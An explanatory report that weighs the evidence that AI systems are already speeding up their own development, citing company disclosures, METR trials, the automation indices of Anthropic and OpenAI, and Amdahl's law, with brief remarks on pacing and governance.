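# Is recursive self-improvement in AI already under way? The evidence, the arguments and what they mean for governance

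## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would it mean for it to be happening now?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve the systems or methods that produce the next AI systems, so that each round strengthens the following one. In its full form, the end point of this process, an AI system would design and train its successor without human direction. The idea is nearly as old as AI research and was theoretical for most of that time. In 2026, leading AI companies began to say that it had started, at least in part, inside their own laboratories. Others think the same facts show only that engineers have a better tool.

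The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had required only that the machine be "good enough" to take over the design of a better one.

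For a long time there was little reason to treat this as a practical matter. As Chen, Wang and Qu point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), theorists described the end point decades before any system could plausibly have attempted it. Good himself thought that the designers of his machine would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought. He considered computers faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but less imaginative.

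Good also asserted the explosion more than he derived it. If every improvement is harder to find than the last, a series of machines that design better machines can slow down rather than speed up. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with Good's paragraph but treats the question of how fast such growth would be as an open problem. Good's 1965 premise was also a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, whereas the models of 2026 outdo people at some parts of AI development and lag behind them at others.

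### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts. The model first learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training adjusts the numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work of developing AI into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the computing infrastructure and overseeing the training. AI has advanced furthest in engineering. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Claude also fixes faults. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands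 of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same job would ordinarily take two to three days of work.

AI research consists largely of experiments. In a typical one, researchers change one thing in the training of a small model, such as the mixture of data, and measure whether the result improves before paying for a full-sized run. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out an experiment once somebody has specified it well. The company still sees large gaps in what researchers call research taste, the judgement needed to pick worthwhile problems, tell sound results from misleading ones and know when to give up on an approach.

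All of it uses compute, the computing power needed to train models, run them and test ideas. An AI system cannot replace missing chips, but it can write faster training code so that existing chips get more done. Chen and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that discovers algorithms, some of which are then used in the infrastructure for AI development.

The remaining ingredient is data, much of which is no longer text from the internet. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry that builds practice environments for reinforcement learning. A firm might hire a specialist in cross-border buyouts to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments and train their models in them. Agents, meaning AI models that act through tools over many steps,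 could now do parts of this work too, starting with interviewing the specialist. Models also generate training data for themselves.

### Four claims under one name

AI can therefore enter every step, at very different depths. That is why "it is already happening" is such a slippery sentence. It can mean any of these:

1. **AI R&D automation.** AI systems do part of the work of building AI. Records of who wrote the code and who ran the experiments can establish this.
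2. **Acceleration.** Because of that work, AI capabilities improve faster than they otherwise would. Here one needs a measure of capability over time, and some way to separate the contribution of AI from that of extra chips and extra staff.
3. **Compounding.** The better models go back into the work and speed up the next round, whose models speed up the round after that. Only a series of rounds can show it.
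4. **Full recursive self-improvement.** An AI system builds its successor alone. One real case would be enough.

In the weakest sense, in which AI models help build their successors, recursive self-improvement has been under way for some time. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The amount of work AI does has since become large. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's figure that its agents do three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. That figure measures how much work the agents do, not how fast the models improve.

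In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review of the code became a new bottleneck. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

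If a project takes five days of writing and five of review, making the writing eight times faster cuts the total from ten days to about 5.6, which makes the whole project about 1.8 times faster. Even instant writing would only make it twice as fast. Faster projects would then speed up AI progress only if those projects were limiting it, rather than something else, such as a shortage of compute for experiments.

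A real acceleration does not necessarily compound. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research and then never helped any further, progress would run at twice its old speed indefinitely. That would matter enormously, but the faster research would not lead to further acceleration. The acceleration compounds only if each new model adds to the speedup from its predecessor by enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding improvements.

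METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). METR attributes most of the change to the company's own use of AI, according to invertedpassion, who also warns that Anthropic did not let METR share many important data points. The finding bears directly on acceleration but is much weaker evidence of compounding, because one doubling is consistent both with development that will keep speeding up and with a one-time increase in speed.

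Compounding and full recursive self-improvement can also each happen without the other. In one of the futures Anthropic sketches, gains compound while people continue to set research directions and judge results. An AI system might also build its successor unaided but slowly, for example if a shortage of chips held it back much as it holds back a human team. Anthropic expects the pace in that world to depend entirely on available compute and how quickly anyone finds ways to use it more efficiently.

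### Fixed tests and open-ended improvement

Somebody or something has to decide whether a changed system is better than the old one, and much of the research on self-improving AI depends on how that decision is made.

Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what improves and by who checks the improvement. In 393 papers, the system's behaviour in use improves, for example when a model revises its own draft. In 340, the model itself improves through training on data or rewards that it generated. Another 318 concern the evaluator, the mechanism that scores the results, 139 concern automating research, and 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. For the second criterion, either a person reviews each change, an automatic signal checks it and a person audits the outcomes, or nobody outside the system checks it.

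The survey's main distinction is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. For example, a model might rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests that the model can't change. The gains are easy to check, and they level off. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the process by which it improves, and no fixed external evaluator remains. If the same model wrote its own tests, a rising score could mean better programs or just easier tests.

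There is evidence that external feedback matters. Chen and colleagues cite an influential study by Huang and co-workers, which found that without such feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and can make their answers worse by trying. Newer systems almost always pair self-criticism with an external check, such as running the code.

Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind of self-improvement, but the sample limits how reassuring this is. It favours recent and busy topics, 74% of the papers date from 2026, and only one person checked the automatic classification. More seriously, the survey includes work from inside the leading companies only if they publish it, so the most advanced practice may differ from what the survey found.

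A bounded loop can also run with little supervision. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. The loop involved little human labour, but it was still bounded because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Such loops can automate a great deal of research and may well accelerate it. But a model that reaches the top score on a fixed test has nothing more to gain from it. Someone then has to supply a harder or more relevant test, and as long as people do that, the recursion still depends on them.

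### What the companies mean by the term

AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently. ABC News reported in September 2026 that some count any case in which AI helps improve models, while others require full autonomy. That month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is therefore claiming to have automated some AI R&D, but not to have reached full autonomy, since humans still direct the work.

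Anthropic's use of the term has varied. In May 2026 the company said it saw signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) equated this acceleration with recursive self-improvement. In June Anthropic applied the term to something far more demanding, a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and added, "We are not there yet".

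Then in September Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said that "it is starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The June and September statements are compatible, although they can look like a reversal. The June denial concerns full recursive self-improvement, whereas the September statement concerns acceleration caused mainly by AI, and perhaps the beginnings of compounding. For Anthropic's part in that acceleration, Amodei links to the June essay, which had already said that AI was speeding up AI development and that a conservative reading of the evidence implied "compounding acceleration". For the rest of the industry, he links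 to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist with a section on pacing recursive self-improvement. Amodei had also distinguished the loop from its end point in January, when *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) described a feedback loop that was gathering speed and might be one to two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next autonomously.

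His later wording is more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which makes sense only if that has not happened yet. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the capabilities of later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses this offer as hopelessly inadequate. The waiting period would have no point unless Anthropic normally used new models for that research straight away.

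The ambiguity also appears in careful work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that full automation is what makes recursive self-improvement possible. A few sentences later they quote Amodei's statement that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen, although neither they nor Amodei believes that AI research is fully automated.

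The September statement is compatible with the June essay but could still be false, because it also dates a drastic speed-up to the summer of 2026 and names AI as the primary cause. Even if Claude had written an entire codebase, that would not prove either claim.

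## How much of the work of building AI is done by AI?

Only the companies can count how much of their development work AI does, and they choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes public knowledge of the subject as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Benchmarks, the standard tests that outsiders can run on a model, are a poor substitute. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI takes over in practice. The most detailed disclosures of 2026 come from Anthropic and OpenAI, but they count different things: lines of code, graded tasks and hours of agent runtime.

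### Who wrote the code

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. In a securities filing that Infobae reported in October, Anthropic said Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

Engineers changed how they used the models over the same period. Until 2025 they mostly asked a chatbot for a short piece of code and pasted it into their editor. Then Claude began to write and edit whole files, and later to run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Pasted code is hard to trace to a chatbot, so the early figure may be somewhat too low, but not by nearly enough to explain the rise.

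For the May figure, Anthropic counted only the lines that engineers had merged into production code and that its records could attribute to Claude, which left out scripts and experimental code. The company considers the figure conservative because the records miss some of Claude's work and because the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person typed. Anthropic's leaders had already put the share at 90% or more by including scripts and experiments, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 80% in May to 90% in September is a real change and how much could come from a broader definition.

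"Written by Claude" also covers very different divisions of labour. An engineer may specify a function's inputs and outputs and read every line Claude returns, or may describe a bug in one sentence and accept the fix. Claude wrote all of the code in both cases. The count also leaves out code review, some of which AI now does. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they are merged. Anthropic ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

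AI's share of the code can rise without AI taking over anything a person used to do. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic cites this as an example of work that otherwise would not have happened. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand while Claude adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have written, Claude's share is 90% but the engineer's job has not changed.

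Some of those extra lines are valuable, as the 800 fixes presumably were. But a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of very low value. Its author guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. This is only a guess, but it illustrates why writing 90% of the code is not the same as doing 90% of the engineering.

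### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Code is only one product of AI development, so a better measure would start from all the work that people and agents do. Anthropic's earlier attempt relied heavily on asking its staff. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, held 53 interviews and studied records of how they used Claude Code (Anthropic, 2025). In September 2026 it published a more ambitious measure, an index of how far Claude has automated the company's research and development.

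Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index together with measures of agent oversight and compute. The post appeared days after Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown, and the company wants the public to be able to see how far AI is building its own next version. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site, describes the method:

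1. Anthropic drew a sample of about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records for July 2026, including Slack messages and other internal documents.
2. It grouped them into 542 nodes at different levels of detail. Of these, 378 are the narrowest categories of task.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task.
4. A separate Claude model gave each one an automation level, from AL0 to AL5.

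The levels come from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Economists often track automation by breaking jobs into tasks using O*NET, an American database, and Epoch AI wanted a similar breakdown of AI research. Its staff drew up a list of over sixty tasks in six categories from published work and brainstorming, rated each task from 0 to 5, and called the result a best first attempt. Anthropic's version is considerably better because it has roughly six times as many narrow tasks and draws them from the records of a working laboratory.

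At AL0, no AI takes part. Above that, AI assists, then collaborates, then leads. According to IT之家, AI at AL4 can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise, which seems to be what Anthropic means by "leads". At AL5, AI needs no people. The results for August 2026 follow. The figure for "collaborates" alone is calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

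| How people and AI share the work | Share of measured AI R&D at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| AI runs fully autonomously | None |
| AI leads | About 26% |
| AI collaborates | At least about 64% |
| AI assists, or takes no part | Less than 10% |

In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

Claude can lead a quarter of the tasks at Anthropic without directing a quarter of its research. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, associates the step from collaborating to leading with more consequential decisions, such as which direction AI research should take. But under the description of AL4, a person still writes the high-level prompt, and so decides that the task is worth doing.

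The jump from under 1% to 26% also needs careful interpretation, because the index has thresholds. If Claude could do most of a task in February but needed a person to step in once or twice, and by August it no longer did, the task moves from "collaborates" to "leads" even though Claude's contribution has grown only a little. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, one good model could have moved them all above it at once. The figures therefore show that people went from working alongside Claude to supervising it on a substantial part of the work, not that Claude did 26 times as much of the work as six months before. For anyone worried about control, the move to supervision is arguably more important than the growth in Claude's contribution.

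### How far to trust the index

Claude both investigates the tasks and grades them. Using a separate model as the judge protects against some errors, but not those that both models share. One plausible error is that a grader working from written records gives agents too much credit, because agents leave long, tidy logs of everything they do, while a researcher's decisive idea may leave a single line in Slack. If the grader and the records stayed comparable, a constant bias of this kind would distort the 26% figure more than the rise since February. But the task list comes from July and probably fits February's mix of work less well.

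The obvious check is to have people, or another company's model, regrade a sample of the same tasks. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measures like this one. Recent experience suggests that outside access helps the evaluators more than the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That reason is sensible, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions mean that readers must take the conclusions largely on trust.

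The weight given to each task matters at least as much as its grade. "26% of the work" could mean 26% of the kinds of task, of the individual tasks, or of the hours spent on them, and these shares can differ widely. Suppose a laboratory has only two kinds of task. Each month, its staff restart crashed training jobs 90 times, at one hour each, and plan experiments ten times, at 21 hours each. If AI leads all of the restarts and none of the planning, it leads 50% of the kinds of task, 90% of the individual tasks and 30% of the hours.

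Even weighting tasks by hours is ambiguous once automation begins. If AI takes over the restarts completely, they count for nothing when tasks are weighted by current human hours, but still count for 30% when weighted by the hours people used to need. To judge the pace of progress, one would also want to know which tasks hold up everything else, and none of these schemes gives those tasks extra weight.

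These objections make the 26% a rough estimate, but they cast much less doubt on the broader finding that AI takes a substantial part in over 90% of the measured work. That finding would be badly wrong only if the graders had mistaken marginal help for collaboration across most of the laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with the code records.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, The Information reported, Pachocki predicted that OpenAI would have AI systems able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the September 2026 target.

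The milestone requires only well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them a few days long. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose and defined the goal itself, then graded its own performance. The objection is fair, because OpenAI mentions its measurements only in general terms and gives no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell what result would have counted as failure.

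The figures it did publish are mostly about how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day, at the prices that outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000 worth. Some people thus run large teams of agents, far more than the typical researcher does. These figures count everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

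OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures runtime. The company adds up the time that all of its agents run, divides by eight hours and compares the result with the staff's working days. The agents' total was below the human total until June 2026. Runtime measures neither difficulty nor success, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI has gained three researchers for each existing one, though Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound that way. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday, while one that solves the same problem in ten minutes adds a forty-eighth of a workday. A faster model could therefore lower the figure while getting more done.

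OpenAI's post also sorts the text that its agents produce by Epoch AI's six categories, which run from deciding what to work on, through design, building, running and analysis, to communicating results. In January most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities, but measuring the amount of text understates planning, because a decision to drop a line of research may take one sentence while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of lines.

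OpenAI also used a model to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. A definition that includes "under human direction" allows for this, but it also covers tasks that take several days, and these tasks would take a person at most one working day. The success rates cover only tasks whose outcome the model could determine, which may well be the more clear-cut ones.

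The best evidence may be that OpenAI researchers are asking colleagues for help less often. Some teams there hold office hours where researchers can get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell at several of these teams' sessions in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. This evidence doesn't depend on a model's grading. Researchers apparently now ask agents instead of colleagues, and they would be unlikely to keep doing so if the answers were useless.

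Whether "intern" is the right word depends on what one expects of an intern. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Yet in a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is stronger than GPT-5.6, real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees. These results are compatible, because a model could be better than an intern at most tasks and still not be good enough to hire. Brown was also comparing a model with an intern task by task, and Epoch AI's work is research about AI, not the building of it.

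OpenAI published no estimate of the share of its research that AI leads, or of the share that AI does at all, so it cannot be compared with Anthropic on this measure. The 3.1 figure does not provide that share, because agent-workdays cannot be converted to human workdays at a fixed rate.

### What a share of work can show

Suppose building a model takes 100 tasks. Ninety take an hour each. The other ten, such as choosing which ideas deserve a large training run and deciding whether to believe the results, take 40 hours each. One person doing all the tasks in turn would take 490 hours.

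AI then takes over the ninety short tasks and does them instantly. The company can truthfully say it has automated 90% of the tasks, but the project still takes 400 hours, so it is only about 1.2 times faster. If all the tasks had been equally long, automating 90% of them would have made the project ten times faster.

The share of tasks led by AI can also stay the same while the project speeds up. If AI helps people finish the ten long tasks in half the time, the project takes 200 hours and runs about two and a half times faster than at the start, but AI still leads 90% of the tasks. OpenAI says that as automation proceeds in its own laboratory, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

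Real work is less rigid than this example. People can work in parallel, drop some tasks and invent others. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considers the extreme case in which non-coding work is a strict bottleneck. If that work used to take half of everyone's time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. Anthropic's code output per engineer has grown far more than that, which suggests either that the bottleneck is less strict or that much of the new code serves purposes nobody would have spent time on before. In either case, the growth in code is not a reliable measure of the growth in research.

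According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the company's merged production code. The company also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The share of work done by AI is a better guide to dependence and supervision. It indicates how much would stop if the models became unavailable, and where people have moved from doing the work to checking it. It also becomes a better guide to speed as it approaches 100%. In the example, going from 0% to 90% saves 90 hours. Going from 90% to 99% saves another 360, which leaves people with a single 40-hour task and makes the project about twelve times faster than it was at the start. The last few tasks can therefore matter more than all the others together, and at both companies they include deciding what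 to work on.

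## How much faster does AI make the people who build it?

Uplift is how many times more a researcher or engineer gets done with AI than without it. If an engineer finishes a job in two hours that would otherwise have taken six, the uplift on that job is 3. People measuring uplift can easily record the two hours, but they have to estimate the six. They might use a similar task done without AI, the same person's output in an earlier year or the person's own guess, and the result depends a great deal on which they choose.

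### METR's randomised trials

A randomised trial is the best way to supply the missing comparison, and METR ran one in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help to write. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

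The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Across 246 tasks, AI lengthened them by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones reasonably well, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that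 the reduced effort contributed to the slowdown.

The trial was a hard test for AI because the developers knew their code extremely well, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. The models are also long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about a laboratory in late 2026. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured speed is still relevant, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies consists of what staff believe.

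METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. For those ten, METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. These estimates correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04 respectively, and both intervals include no effect.

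By then, however, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they would not want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks the coin flip had assigned to manual work. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

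For example, a developer might have ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, an uplift of 2.8. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial finds no uplift. METR thinks the bias is limited because the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, but that is less reassuring if the missing tasks are long.

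METR called its new data "only very weak evidence" for how far the speed-up had grown. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR was more confident that recent models "cause material acceleration", though it also called the trial method unreliable. Recent models probably do cause material acceleration, but the evidence comes more from what developers said and refused to do than from the measured times.

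Many developers now also run several agents at once, and it is hard to say how long a task took if the developer did something else in the meantime. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) tried to avoid this problem by having GPT-5 read transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its staff. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results, leaving out failed and abandoned work. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. But people choose to use agents where agents help, so the speedup over a whole working week must be lower. The model's estimates of the time needed without AI are also still guesses.

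### Code per engineer at Anthropic

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. Thomas Kwa, whose analysis is discussed below, puts it at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's own figure for the second quarter is eight times. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes a securities filing in which the company puts daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 average.

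A jump from eight to 45 in one quarter is odd, and it is hard to reconcile with another Anthropic figure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own staff, found that engineers made 5.1 times as many commits, or saved batches of changes, as in December 2025, according to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). If commits stayed the same size, that increase would raise code output from 2.5 times the old level to about 13 times. For the figure to reach 45, the average commit must have become much larger, output must have surged after the commit count ended, or the filing must use a different measure of code.

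Anthropic thinks even the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity. It says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, so staff have no direct reason to pad their code. Many of its employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by May 2026.

Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time, comparing 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not. This is more informative than comparing years because it removes fixed differences between people and changes that affected everyone in a given month, which matters at a company that tripled in size within a year. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents. In comparisons of code by the same person, in the same month and part of the codebase, people deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than hand-written code.

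This is good evidence against the idea that agents mostly produce code that breaks. It is weaker evidence that the code is useful, because a working tool that nobody needs can stay in a codebase for a long time. The study also acknowledges that the engineers chose when to adopt agents. An engineer who adopted them at the start of a large coding project would have written more code that month anyway.

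People have become the slow part of the work. For every hour that employees worked in August 2026, their interactive agents ran for six hours, or 19 in the research organisation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before. In a sample of chats with Claude, the share devoted to managing agents, such as planning their work or building dashboards to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%.

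### What Anthropic's researchers believe

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. This restriction is sensible because it excludes tools and clean-up jobs that people take on only because AI makes them easy.

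The company expects the true uplift was somewhat lower. It suspects many respondents did not think carefully about the question, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. Still, it finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

Taken literally, a fourfold uplift is a very large claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one test, which is whether Anthropic would be just as happy if it lost its AI systems and every technical employee instead did four hours of work in each hour without getting tired. If so, the author would expect powerful AI far sooner.

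METR's first trial gives a very rough idea of how far off such answers can be. The developers estimated their uplift at 1.25, but the measured value was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's median by the same factor gives 2.7. There is no strong reason to expect the same error from Anthropic's researchers, who have far more practice with agents than METR's developers had but were also rating their own employer's product.

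### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law also applies to one person's week. A researcher who spends half the week coding and now codes eight times faster works about 1.8 times faster overall, the same speed-up as in the earlier example of a project split between writing and reviewing. Instant coding would raise this only to 2, because other work already takes up nearly 90% of the shortened working time.

By the same law, the staff poll's median answer of a fourfold speed-up requires AI to speed up at least three-quarters of the old working week, and three-quarters is enough only if those tasks become instant. If AI made tasks eight times faster, it would have to cover about 86% of the week. So the median answer can only be right if AI also helps a great deal with designing experiments, reading results and writing them up, or if these researchers used to spend most of their time coding.

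Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of work. But when AI makes code faster to write, a researcher may run five variants of an experiment instead of arguing about which one to run. The extra variants have some value that the law doesn't count.

### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa (2026) allows for this change in behaviour by asking what the eightfold rise in code implies about researchers' total output if they divide their time sensibly. Others at METR disagree with him, and although Claude checked his mathematics, no second person did.

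His simplest model treats research output as the product of code and everything else, each raised to a power that reflects its share of working time before AI:

output = code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, *a* is 0.5. With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Code and other work may not combine the way the simple model assumes. They may be complements, like left and right shoes, so that more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. Or they may be substitutes, so that trying an idea in code can replace thinking it through. Kwa therefore uses a more general model with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for complements, above 1 for substitutes and exactly 1 in the simple model.

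Surprisingly, the answer hardly depends on whether code and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, people spend less time coding once it becomes fast, so an eightfold rise in code output requires a large gain in output per hour of coding. If they are substitutes, people spend more time coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough. The differences in coding time and output per hour nearly cancel in the overall estimate. The upper half of this table works through Kwa's equations for an eightfold rise, and the lower half applies them to the 45-fold figure, which was not yet available to him.

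| Rise in code | Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 8 times | 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 8 times | 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 45 times | 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 45 times | 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 45 times | 2 | 23 | 96% | 12 |

The near-cancellation happens to hold for numbers close to eight but not at 45, where the same model allows anything from about 4 to 12.

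Even at eight, the result depends on several assumptions. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time, a share he chose because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. In his simple model, the uplift is 1.9 if the true share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. He also assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the work, so his estimate is too low if it does help.

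The most doubtful assumption is that a line of code accomplishes as much as it used to, because AI tends to write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers with access to AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task, with a central estimate of about 1.8. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.8 lowers the uplift to about 2.1. Kwa replies that verbosity cannot explain most of the increase during 2026, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level.

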